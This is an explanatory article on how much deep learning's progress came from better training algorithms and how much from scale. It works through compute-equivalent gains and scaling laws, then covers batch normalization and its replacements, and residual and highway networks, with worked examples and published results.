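# Batch normalization, residual networks and transformers: how much of deep learning's progress came from better learning algorithms and how much from scale

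## Learning algorithms, trained models and how progress is measured

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Since 2012 these networks have gone from labelling photographs to holding conversations and writing software. Over the same period, researchers found better designs, and companies used far more computing power and data for training. Three of the best-known designs are batch normalization (2015), which rescales the signals inside a network during training; residual networks (2015), which add shortcuts around groups of layers; and the transformer (2017), which gives each word in a text a direct connection to other words, however far away. People have long argued about how much of the improvement came from designs like these and how much from scale, and more recently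 some have tried to measure it.

### How a network learns

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of adjustable numbers called weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as setting every negative number to zero. Without these nonlinear functions, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single multiplication, and extra layers wouldn't let the network compute anything more. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of each pixel and the last holds a score for each possible label. The fixed pattern of operations is called the network's architecture.

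At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is useless. To improve the output, training needs a loss, a single number that measures how bad it is. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over a lot of text. If the right token always gets a probability of one in four, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the model's perplexity, which here is 4, meaning that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the loss on held-out data, which is text not used in training, because a model can do well on its training text by memorizing it.

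Gradient descent is the method that brings the loss down. For each weight *w*, calculus gives the slope of the loss *L*, and the method moves the weight a small step downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. In a toy network with one weight, the output is the weight times the input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and the weight starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope is −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 raises the weight by 0.8 to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6, and the squared error drops to 5.76. Real training updates every weight at once, on a fresh batch of examples at each step, for many thousands of steps. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one sweep from the last layer back to the first, and an optimizer is the rule that turns slopes into steps.

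Nothing in that procedure mentions cats or grammar. The people who write the training code do not write what the network ends up doing.

### The outer and the inner algorithm

Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) distinguishes an inner algorithm from an outer algorithm, using the example of a program that learns to play PacMan. The inner algorithm, also called the trained model, takes in pixels and outputs a sequence of moves. The outer algorithm, which people wrote, is a learning algorithm, probably some form of gradient descent, that keeps editing the inner algorithm so that it plays better. Byrnes compares the outer algorithm's code to the human genome, the training to what a person learns in a lifetime, and the trained PacMan player to the way an adult thinks and acts.

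Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects people to write the learning algorithm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could learn and reason about more or less anything. Others expect a blind outer search to design a mind nobody understands, much as evolution produced human intelligence. Byrnes points out that people invented and programmed every well-known learning algorithm so far, and he thinks this was no accident. Automated search is good for finding algorithms that are too complicated to write by hand and need so little compute that the search can run them millions of times. An image classifier meets both conditions, but a learning algorithm meets neither, because its principles are fairly simple and a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

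A commenter under the post was not convinced by the historical argument. The commenter said that machine learning, unlike aircraft design, already relies on an enormous automated search, and that the inner algorithms this search produces had improved massively despite "very little change in our outer algorithms". Byrnes partly agreed but added that there had been "important changes in outer algorithms too", naming transformers, BatchNorm and ResNets. He said these changes had come in parallel with the scaling up of existing algorithms, and he did not think the commenter would disagree.

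Neither of them quantified how much those inventions had contributed, but their remarks, taken a little further, lead to different predictions. If the outer algorithm had hardly mattered, someone could run the code of 2012 on the computers and data of 2021 and get something close to a 2021 model. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance would have stayed about the same. If the inventions on Byrnes's list did matter, the old code would perform far worse with the same computers and data, or fail to train at all, and a modern network without one of the inventions would need much more computation to perform as well. Elsewhere in the post, he credits both invention and scale when he explains that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, did not exist five years earlier because nobody had invented transformers yet, "let alone scaled them up".

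It is also possible that the two were talking about different things. "Very little change" fairly describes how much of the code is different. A residual connection, for example, is one extra addition per group of layers. "Important" describes the change's effect on the result. A tiny edit can have a huge effect, in which case both remarks are true.

A different commenter complained that the post ignored the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods given more computation eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. Byrnes answered that Sutton was warning against hand-coding facts about the world, such as the value of a queen in chess, not against writing learning algorithms. Every success Sutton cites is a learning algorithm that a person wrote. Byrnes's reading seems right, and it means that even if most of the progress came from scale, it still required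 an outer algorithm that could make use of the scale.

The line between outer and inner algorithms is not always clear. Architecture belongs to both. People choose the pattern of layers, and training only sets the weights, but the finished model runs through those same layers every time anyone uses it. An optimizer belongs more clearly to the outer algorithm, because it stops running when training ends. Some trained models also do a kind of learning. As the first commenter pointed out, GPT-3 can take in a thousand-word article and answer questions about it without any change to its weights. Byrnes accepted that the model's 96 layers were "learning" in some sense, though not in the way he thought AGI would require. He also found the distinction unhelpful for people, who are always learning as they think.

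Training data is part of neither the learning algorithm nor the trained model, but people choose, filter and sometimes manufacture it, and this can matter as much as a new architecture. In an essay for its Gradient Updates newsletter, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress" because better data may account for a good part of what people credit to algorithms. One of its examples is DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training computation. That is a more than thirtyfold saving in computation only if we leave out the training of BERT, which DistilBERT depended on.

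The training recipe includes the architecture, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the weight initialization and everything else people choose about training except the data and the amount of computation. Progress can come from the recipe, the data or the compute, and a study can isolate the effect of one only by holding the other two constant.

### Counting compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The same abbreviation sometimes means operations per second, which is a measure of a chip's speed. As a rule of thumb, training a transformer takes about 6 × weights × tokens FLOPs. For each token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out the slopes takes about four more operations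 per weight. A model with a billion weights that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore uses about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

When researchers train the same recipe at many sizes, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve. They call the fitted curve a scaling law, and a common form is

L = E + aC^(−α)

where *C* is training compute and the other letters are constants that the fit supplies. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict every next word of a text that could have gone several ways. The second term is the part that compute can remove. The exponent α says how fast it goes, and in practice it goes slowly. Suppose α is 0.1. Ten times the compute then removes about a fifth of the removable part, and cutting it in half takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the compute. The curve also assumes that someone has split each budget sensibly between a bigger model and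 more data. If they haven't, the recipe looks worse than it is.

This slowness is the reason for measuring improvements in compute. A new design might lower the loss from 2.70 to 2.60, and it's hard to know whether to be impressed. The better question is how much extra compute the old recipe would have needed to get to 2.60. The answer is the compute-equivalent gain. In symbols, if the new recipe reaches some loss with compute *C*, and the old recipe needs *C*_old to reach the same loss, then

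f(C) = C_old / C

In an example with invented numbers, the old recipe needs 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to reach a loss of 2.60, and the new one needs 3 × 10²⁰, so the gain is 3. If *E* is 1.7 and α is 0.1, the old recipe would reach a loss of about 2.70 on the smaller budget. The new recipe therefore lowers the loss by less than 4% at that budget, but the old one would need three times the compute to match it. The essay from Epoch AI describes this gain as a shift of the curve to the left, and multiplies it by the actual compute to get "effective compute", which for the new recipe is 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the amount the old one would need for the same loss.

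The measured gain can depend on whether researchers use loss, accuracy on a set of images or scores on a knowledge test. Test scores in particular can overstate the gain, because developers can tune a model to the test.

### What a design can contribute

In the simplest case, a design reduces the compute a training run needs by the same factor whether the run is small or huge. Then *f(C)* is a constant, and the new curve is the old one shifted to the left. Such an improvement is called scale-invariant, and a laboratory can measure its factor with small models. Many improvements are given a single factor, whether or not anyone has checked that it holds at every size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post about language models, gives a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some of a network's weights for each token, and perhaps 3 for the heavily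 optimized version in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

Other designs make larger training runs possible. Suppose a network with a hundred layers fails to learn under the old method, however much compute it gets, but learns well under the new one. Then there is no *C*_old at that size to put into the formula. Calling the gain infinite would not be very useful, and neither would comparing the new network with the best small network the old method could train, which would give a modest figure. A FLOP count can also miss the benefit of a design that lets thousands of chips work at the same time, which may shorten a run from several years to several weeks without saving any arithmetic.

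A design can also help more in larger runs, which is called a scale-dependent improvement. The new curve is then steeper than the old one, and *f(C)* rises with *C*. For example, a gain of 2 in a small experiment might be 20 in a large one. Researchers cannot distinguish this from a constant saving with a single measurement, so they have to compare the two recipes at several sizes. But they rarely have the money to test the old recipe at the largest size, so the gain there, which matters most, is usually an extrapolation.

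One design can do more than one of these things, and a change that looks trivial when people first try it may matter later. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses an error in how laboratories set up their training runs. It suggests that nobody noticed for so long because the error probably made little difference until the runs were huge, and because finding it meant paying for a series of very large runs.

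Scale-dependence also offers a way to reconcile the two remarks from 2021. The Epoch AI essay's guess is that software progress, including better data, cuts the compute needed for a given capability by about ten times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Across the published estimates it collects, the error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. At ten times a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, in 2019, yet the two are not very different as algorithms. The essay gives two explanations and describes both as important. Much of the gain may have come from better data, in which case the outer algorithm could have changed as little as the commenter said. Or a few changes to the outer algorithm may have become more valuable as compute grew, so that companies got more out of the same inventions by building larger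 computers.

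## Batch normalization

Batch normalization is the oldest of the three inventions Byrnes named. Each layer of a deep network works on the output of the layer before it, so a small change to the early weights can grow as it passes through the later layers. People who trained such networks had to choose the starting weights carefully and keep the learning rate low, which made training slow. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), two researchers at Google, addressed this in *Batch Normalization* by rescaling the numbers inside the network at every training step.

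### How it works

Consider a single unit in one layer, meaning one of the numbers the layer computes, just before the nonlinear function. Each of the *m* examples in a training batch gives this unit its own value, *x*₁ to *x*ₘ. Batch normalization takes the mean and the variance of these values, uses them to standardize each value, and then applies a scale and a shift:

μ = (1/m) Σ xᵢ

σ² = (1/m) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²

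x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. Training learns γ and β by gradient descent, along with the weights.

Suppose a batch of four images gives the unit the values 3, 9, 11 and 17. The mean is 10. The squared distances from the mean are 49, 1, 1 and 49, so the variance is 25 and the standard deviation is 5. The standardized values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. If the scale γ is 2 and the shift β is 1, the next step receives −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8. If γ is 5 and β is 10, it receives the original 3, 9, 11 and 17. The scale and shift are included so that a network that would do better without the standardization can learn to undo it.

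In an image network, most layers slide small sets of weights across the whole picture, and each set produces a grid of numbers. Ioffe and Szegedy pool the values from every position in the grid and every image in the batch, so the same mean, variance, γ and β apply to the whole grid.

Backpropagation has to account for how the mean and variance depend on the weights. In early experiments, Ioffe and Szegedy computed these statistics outside the gradient step, and the model blew up. An update could raise a constant that the layer adds to its output, but the normalization would subtract the increase. The loss stayed the same, so the next update raised the constant further.

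Normalization also keeps the overall size of a unit's weights from affecting its standardized values. If all the weights feeding a unit become ten times larger, so do its values, their mean and their standard deviation, so the standardized values stay the same. The slope of the loss with respect to those weights becomes ten times smaller, so weights that have grown large change more slowly. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, proved that this makes the learning rate easier to choose, because even with a constant rate for these weights, such as 0.3, gradient descent approaches a point where the slope is zero about as fast as the best guarantee for a carefully tuned rate.

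During training, the network's output for one photograph depends on the other photographs in the batch. If the fourth image in the example gave 57 instead of 17, the mean would be 20 and the third image's standardized value would fall from 0.2 to about −0.4, although that image had not changed. The finished network should label each photograph independently of the others, so after training Ioffe and Szegedy replace the batch's mean and variance with fixed averages collected over many training batches. Normalization is then one multiplication and one addition with constant numbers, which engineers can merge into the neighbouring weights so that it adds no computation when people use the model.

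### The ImageNet experiments

Ioffe and Szegedy tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a version of Google's Inception network that had 13.6 million weights. Without batch normalization, the network reached its best accuracy, 72.2%, after 31 million steps of 32 images each.

| Network | Initial learning rate | Steps to 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
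| Plain Inception | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Normalization added, nothing else changed | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Normalization, other changes, 5 times the rate | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Normalization, other changes, 30 times the rate | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The best-known result is the third row, where the network needed 14 times fewer steps. Normalization by itself reduced the number of steps by a factor of 2.3. For the third row, Ioffe and Szegedy also removed dropout, a technique that switches off random units to discourage memorization. They cut the penalty on large weights to a fifth, lowered the learning rate six times faster as training went on, distorted the training images less and shuffled them more thoroughly. The shuffling alone added about 1% to the accuracy.

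Every version processed the same number of images per step, so these factors are close to compute-equivalent gains. Normalization deserves credit for more than the factor of 2.3, because it also made some of the tuning behind the larger factors possible. When Ioffe and Szegedy raised the plain network's learning rate fivefold, its weights grew until they overflowed the computer's number format. No gain can be calculated at 74.8% accuracy, because the plain network never reached it. With the sigmoid, an older nonlinear function that flattens out for large inputs, the normalized network reached 69.8%, while the plain one never did better than guessing.

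Averaging the predictions of six normalized networks left the right label out of the five best guesses for 4.82% of the test images. The previous record for this measure, called top-5 error, was 4.94%. Both were lower than the estimated error rate of human raters.

### The dispute over why it works

As the early layers of a network change during training, the distribution of inputs to the later layers drifts, and those layers have to keep readjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this drift "internal covariate shift" and said normalization speeds up training by reducing it. In a small network that read handwritten digits, they found that the inputs to one typical unit drifted considerably without normalization and much less with it. This result doesn't show that the reduced drift made training faster. According to *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt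 objected that nobody had rigorously shown internal covariate shift to be the reason for the speedup.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation that batch normalization helps by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They trained a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and added random noise after each normalization layer. The noise had a nonzero mean and non-unit variance, both of which changed at every step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without normalization, yet training was nearly as fast as with ordinary batch normalization and much better than without it. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalized network from learning anything.

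"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" also defines internal covariate shift as how much a layer's gradient changes when the layers before it update, which is closer to what matters for gradient descent. By this measure, normalized networks often had more shift than unnormalized ones. I find it hard to see how the original explanation could be right given both results.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that normalization makes the loss smoother. Gradient descent assumes that the slope it measures still roughly holds at the end of the step. They checked by moving along the slope and measuring it again, and found that it changed far less in the normalized network, by close to a factor of 100 early in training. They also proved a bound for a single normalization layer. Let ∇L be the list of slopes of the loss with respect to one unit's *m* values, and ∇L̂ the same list once the layer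 is in place. Then

‖∇L̂‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · ( ‖∇L‖² − (1/m)⟨1, ∇L⟩² − (1/m)⟨∇L, x̂⟩² )

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list and ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The first subtracted term is the part of the slope that would move all the values up or down together, and the second is the part that would spread them out. Normalization reverses both movements, so neither can affect the loss any more. The factor in front can exceed one if σ is small, so the bound doesn't guarantee gentler slopes, but Santurkar and colleagues report that σ tends to be large in practice. Other ways of normalizing smoothed the loss about as well and trained about as fast, even though they shifted the distributions more than no normalization did.

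A smoother loss permits larger steps. In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) argued that these larger steps account for most of the benefit. With batch normalization, their 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 in 165 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.1. Without it, they had to lower the rate to 0.0001 and train for about 2,400 passes, and the accuracy was still worse. When they trained the normalized network at 0.0001 too, its advantage disappeared.

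The unnormalized network could not be trained with larger steps because its activations grew from layer to layer until the loss exploded. Normalization resets them at every layer. A single normalization layer at the end of the network allowed a learning rate of 0.03 and gave about two-thirds of the improvement in accuracy.

De and Smith (2020) gave a different account of the main benefit in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*. In a residual network, each block has a skip connection that adds the block's input to the output of the layers it skips, which are called the residual branch. Suppose the signal enters the network with a variance of 1. At the start of training, an unnormalized branch produces an output with the same variance as its input, so each block doubles the variance, which reaches 2^ℓ after ℓ blocks. A normalized branch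 produces an output with a variance of about 1 however large its input is, so the total grows only to about ℓ. At the hundredth block, the normalized branch supplies about 1% of the variance, compared with half for an unnormalized one. Most blocks in a deep normalized network therefore start out passing their input along almost unchanged, which keeps the gradients well behaved.

If this is what matters, shrinking the branches by hand should work as well. De and Smith removed normalization and multiplied each branch by a single learnable number that starts at zero, a one-line change they call SkipInit. These are their test accuracies on CIFAR-10:

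| Method | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| No normalization, multiplier starts at 1 | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| No normalization, each block's output divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |
| SkipInit, multiplier starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |

Dividing by √2 stops the variance from growing but leaves the branch and the skip connection equally strong. This method fails at 1,000 layers, which suggests that controlling the variance is not enough.

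De and Smith also tested the learning-rate explanation on a 16-layer network. With small batches, the normalized network did better even though the best learning rate was about the same with and without normalization, and well below the highest rate at which either network was stable. Higher rates helped only with large batches. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network with SkipInit reached 74.9% accuracy at a batch size of 256, against 75.0% with batch normalization. At a batch size of 4,096, the SkipInit network fell to 70.8%, while the normalized network reached 74.9%.

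The two accounts may conflict less than De and Smith suggest. Bjorck and colleagues used a 110-layer network. Unnormalized networks that deep have the problem De and Smith describe, which could be why this one trained only with tiny steps. For shallower networks and small batches, De and Smith's evidence is better. Their large-batch result also matters for scale, because many chips can share a large batch.

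### Layer normalization and RMSNorm

Dependence on the batch causes problems. With a batch of one, every value equals the mean, so there is nothing left to normalize. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) adds that a batch's statistics can misrepresent the full data, especially early in training. The finished model also uses fixed averages instead of batch statistics, so its computation differs slightly from the one optimized during training.

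Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, avoided all this by averaging in the other direction. They take the mean and variance over the units of a layer for one example. In a language model, each token has its own list of *d* numbers, *h*₁ to *h*_d, and layer normalization computes

LayerNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢ (hᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ, with μ = (1/d) Σ hⱼ and σ² = (1/d) Σ (hⱼ − μ)²

No other example enters the formula, so the computation is identical in training and in use. RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich's *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), leaves out the mean and the shift:

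RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢ hᵢ / √((1/d) Σ hⱼ² + ε)

If 3, 9, 11 and 17 are now four numbers from one token, layer normalization again gives −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, before the scale and shift. RMSNorm divides by the square root of 125, about 11.2, and gives 0.27, 0.80, 0.98 and 1.52.

These two methods became standard in language models. According to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), batch normalization does worse there because its statistics differ between training and use. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek among the model families that use RMSNorm.

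### Training without normalization

SkipInit fell behind at large batch sizes. Brock, De and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, addressed this with adaptive gradient clipping, which limits the update to a unit when its gradient is large compared with its weights. Their largest normalizer-free network reached 86.5% on ImageNet, a record at the time for training without extra data. After pretraining on 300 million labelled images, their networks did substantially better than batch-normalized ones, and the best reached 89.2%. A smaller version matched the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a leading normalized network, and trained 8.7 times faster. The two also differ in architecture, so the speedup can't be attributed to removing normalization alone.

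Those were convolutional networks. For transformers, Zhu and colleagues looked at what layer normalization does to its inputs in trained models. In the deeper layers, a plot of outputs against inputs formed an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the values fell on the nearly straight middle part, and normalization squashed the few extreme ones. They replaced each normalization layer with a function of the same shape, Dynamic Tanh:

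DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

Here α is a learned number, and the function treats every value separately, without computing means or variances. In image classification, replacing normalization with this function raised a large vision transformer's accuracy from 83.1% to 83.6%. Zhu and colleagues also used it to train LLaMA models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion weights on 200 billion tokens each. The final training losses were 0.01 higher than with RMSNorm in the two smaller models and equal in the two larger ones. The language models needed an extra learned multiplier and careful starting values for α. The 70-billion-weight model saw fewer than three tokens per weight, so the comparison gives little evidence about long training runs.

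Dynamic Tanh failed as a replacement for batch normalization in older image networks. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, dropped from 76.2% to 68.9%. SkipInit instead had trouble with transformers. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a vision transformer reached 74.1% accuracy with SkipInit and 82.3% with layer normalization.

In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (December 2025), Chen, Lu and colleagues searched through many functions of this kind and chose Derf, which replaces tanh(αx) with erf(αx + s). The error function, erf, is another S-shaped curve, and *s* is a learned shift. Derf beat layer normalization on images, speech and DNA sequences. The large vision transformer, for example, reached 83.8% accuracy with Derf and 83.1% with layer normalization. On text the two methods tied, both giving a validation loss of 2.94 for a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights.

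Chen and colleagues found that Derf had a higher training loss than normalization in every model they checked. They conclude that Derf fits the training data less closely and generalizes better. This may explain why the two methods tied on text. A large language model is usually trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so it has less opportunity to memorize, and discouraging memorization helps less.

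Other researchers remove normalization after training. Baroni and colleagues did this to make GPT-2 models easier to analyse. They replaced the standard deviation in each layer normalization with a fixed average, one layer at a time, and continued training for 300 to 800 steps in total. The smallest model, with 124 million weights, ended with a loss of 3.08 on web text, compared with 3.01 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept normalization. For the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, the losses were 2.505 and 2.480, and longer training did not close the gap. On a broader collection of text, a few sequences made the largest model so overconfident that its average loss rose to 130.

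A gap of 0.025 looks negligible, but with the illustrative scaling law used earlier, making it up would take almost 40% more compute.

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, fade normalization out during training instead. Each normalization layer outputs a weighted mix of the normalized values and a fixed rescaling, and the weight on the normalized values falls gradually from one to zero. They tested this on models with 1 to 30 million parameters, trained on simple stories. When they kept only the last normalization layer, the loss was 0.7% to 1.5% higher than with full normalization, and the 30-million-parameter model generated text up to 1.18 times faster.

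The last normalization layer was harder to remove. Without it, a model that already ranks the right token highest can lower its loss just by making all its final numbers bigger, which raises the probability it gives that token, so the numbers keep growing. Adding a penalty on their size mostly prevented this, and the loss was then 0.8% to 1.8% above the baseline. It is unknown whether the method works in models with billions of weights. Both removal methods rely on normalization early in training, when an unnormalized network is most likely to fail.

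### What replaceability means for its historical value

If Derf or a normalizer-free network does as well as a normalized one, the compute-equivalent gain of normalization over the best alternative is now about 1, at least for some architectures. In 2015 the alternative was plain Inception, and the gain was 2.3 or 14, depending on how much of the retuning one counts. Only the 2015 comparison is relevant to how much batch normalization contributed to progress at the time. Researchers at MIT have since measured how much compute normalization saves in small language models, which is a separate question.

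The replacements also came from studying normalization itself. De and Smith arrived at SkipInit by working out what batch normalization does to a residual branch, and Zhu and colleagues designed Dynamic Tanh to copy the curve they had seen in layer normalization. Each method kept the effect of normalization that seemed to matter. In trained models, Dynamic Tanh's α ends up close to one divided by the standard deviation of its inputs, which is roughly the factor by which normalization would have scaled them.

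Batch normalization can be replaced, which weakens the idea that deep learning depended on it. SkipInit is a single line of code and could have run on 2015 hardware. If Ioffe and Szegedy had never published, someone might have found SkipInit, or something like it, well before 2020. Batch normalization would then deserve credit for the years it saved, though nobody knows how many.

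## Residual networks

Batch normalization made it possible to train networks with tens of layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) showed that adding layers beyond a certain depth made networks worse. On CIFAR-10, a 56-layer network made more mistakes than a 20-layer one, even on the images it had trained on.

Overfitting can't explain that, because an overfitted network does well on its training images and badly on new ones, while the 56-layer network did worse than the 20-layer one on both. The deeper network also had enough capacity. If the trained 20-layer network were given 36 more layers that each pass their input along unchanged, the resulting 56-layer network would perform exactly as well. A solution at least that good therefore existed, but gradient descent failed to find it. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft called this the degradation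 problem.

### The residual block and its gradient

In a plain network, the output of each layer replaces its input. In a residual block, the skip connection, or shortcut, adds the input *x* to the output *F(x)* of the two or three layers it skips:

y = x + F(x)

To pass its input along unchanged, a plain group of layers has to learn weights that reproduce every number through a nonlinear function, whereas a residual block only has to push *F* to zero. The shortcut has no weights of its own and requires one addition per number.

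It also changes how the gradient travels. Suppose each layer handles a single number, and write *F*ₗ′ for the slope of layer *l*'s output with respect to its input. In a plain stack of *N* layers, the chain rule multiplies the slopes together:

∂L/∂x₀ = ∂L/∂x_N · F₁′ F₂′ … F_N′

In a residual stack, each block's slope is 1 + *F*ₗ′, so

∂L/∂x₀ = ∂L/∂x_N · (1 + F₁′)(1 + F₂′) … (1 + F_N′)

Multiplying out the brackets gives 1, plus each slope on its own, plus every product of two slopes, and so on. The 1 is the direct path, which carries the gradient from the last block to the first without passing through any weights. In a real network, *F*ₗ′ is a table of slopes and the 1 is the identity matrix, but the algebra is the same.

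Suppose there are 50 layers, with slopes that alternate between 0.2 and −0.2. The plain stack shrinks the gradient to about 10⁻³⁵ of its original size, while the residual stack multiplies it by (1.2 × 0.8)²⁵, or about 0.36. Larger weights could prevent the shrinkage in the plain stack, but they would have to be set very precisely, since a slope of 0.8 at every layer still shrinks the gradient to about 0.00001 of its original size and a slope of 1.2 multiplies it by 9,100. The gradient in a residual stack would also grow 9,100-fold if every branch had a slope of +0.2. The branches therefore have to stay small, and De and Smith showed that batch normalization helps keep them small.

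This derivation is often given as the reason residual networks work, but He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients caused the degradation. Their plain networks had batch normalization, and the gradients they measured were a healthy size. Training for three times as many steps didn't help. They suspected that deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, but did not establish the cause.

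### The ImageNet experiments

He and colleagues then trained plain and residual networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. All four used batch normalization after every convolution, and at each depth the two versions had the same number of learned weights and the same training schedule, so the comparison isolates the effect of the shortcut. The table also includes their deeper networks and VGG-16, a leading design from 2014. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong.

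| Network | Multiply-adds per image | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 15.3 billion | 28.07% |
| Plain, 18 layers | 1.8 billion | 27.94% |
| Residual, 18 layers | 1.8 billion | 27.88% |
| Plain, 34 layers | 3.6 billion | 28.54% |
| Residual, 34 layers | 3.6 billion | 25.03% |
| Residual, 50 layers | 3.8 billion | 22.85% |
| Residual, 101 layers | 7.6 billion | 21.75% |
| Residual, 152 layers | 11.3 billion | 21.43% |

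At 18 layers, the shortcut made almost no difference to the final error, although the residual network learned faster early on. At 34 layers, it reduced the error by 3.5 percentage points. The 50-layer network needed barely more computation than the 34-layer one because its blocks reduce the number of channels before the most compute-intensive convolution and increase it again afterwards.

Most of the reduction in arithmetic from VGG-16 to residual networks came from thinner layers and other design changes, although people often cite the comparison as evidence for residual learning. The plain 18-layer network, without shortcuts, already matched VGG-16's accuracy with less than an eighth of the arithmetic. Shortcuts let He and colleagues use part of that reduction to add more layers. Their 152-layer network is far more accurate than VGG-16 and still needs about a quarter less arithmetic.

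Six residual networks combined won the 2015 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 3.57%. According to the competition slides by He, Zhang and colleagues, *Deep Residual Learning*, the winning error had been 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014. The team also came first in the other four main tracks in 2015, which covered finding and outlining objects.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" also tested much deeper networks on CIFAR-10. A plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60%, while a residual network of the same depth had an error of 6.43%. A residual network with 1,202 layers got its training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, higher than the 110-layer residual network's. The likely cause was overfitting, because the network had 19.4 million weights and only 50,000 training images.

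### Highway networks and the clean path

Shortcuts were not new in December 2015. That May, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, had trained networks with hundreds of layers by putting a learned gate on each layer. They took the idea from the LSTM, a network that reads text one step at a time and uses gates to decide what to remember. A highway layer computes

y = T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x

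where *H* is the ordinary layer and the gate *T*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the input the layer transforms and how much it carries through. In the longer *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), they compared plain and highway networks on handwritten digits, trying 100 random combinations of training settings for each type. Plain networks did well at 10 and 20 layers and much worse at 50 and 100. The highway networks did about as well at 100 layers as at 10, and the 100-layer one ended with a loss more than a hundred times lower than a plain network of similar size.

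A residual block is simpler, since nothing scales either the shortcut or the branch. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, tested whether this matters. If every shortcut is multiplied by a number λ, the leading 1 in the gradient becomes λ multiplied by itself once per block. Their 110-layer network has 54 blocks, so with λ = 0.5 the direct path delivers about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the gradient. These are its errors on CIFAR-10 with different shortcuts:

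| Shortcut | Test error |
|---|---|
| Unchanged input | 6.61% |
| None (a plain network) | failed |
| Input halved | failed |
| Input halved, branch halved too | 12.35% |
| Highway gates, best setting | 8.70% |
| Learned 1×1 convolution | 12.22% |

The highway gates worked best with an initial bias of −6, which left them almost closed. Each shortcut then carries about 99.75% of its input, so 87% survives all 54 blocks, but the branch runs at only 0.25% of its normal strength. The learned convolution is the most informative result because it could have learned to copy its input exactly, so it can represent everything the simple shortcut can. It still had a higher training error, which means the problem was optimization, as it had been with the plain networks.

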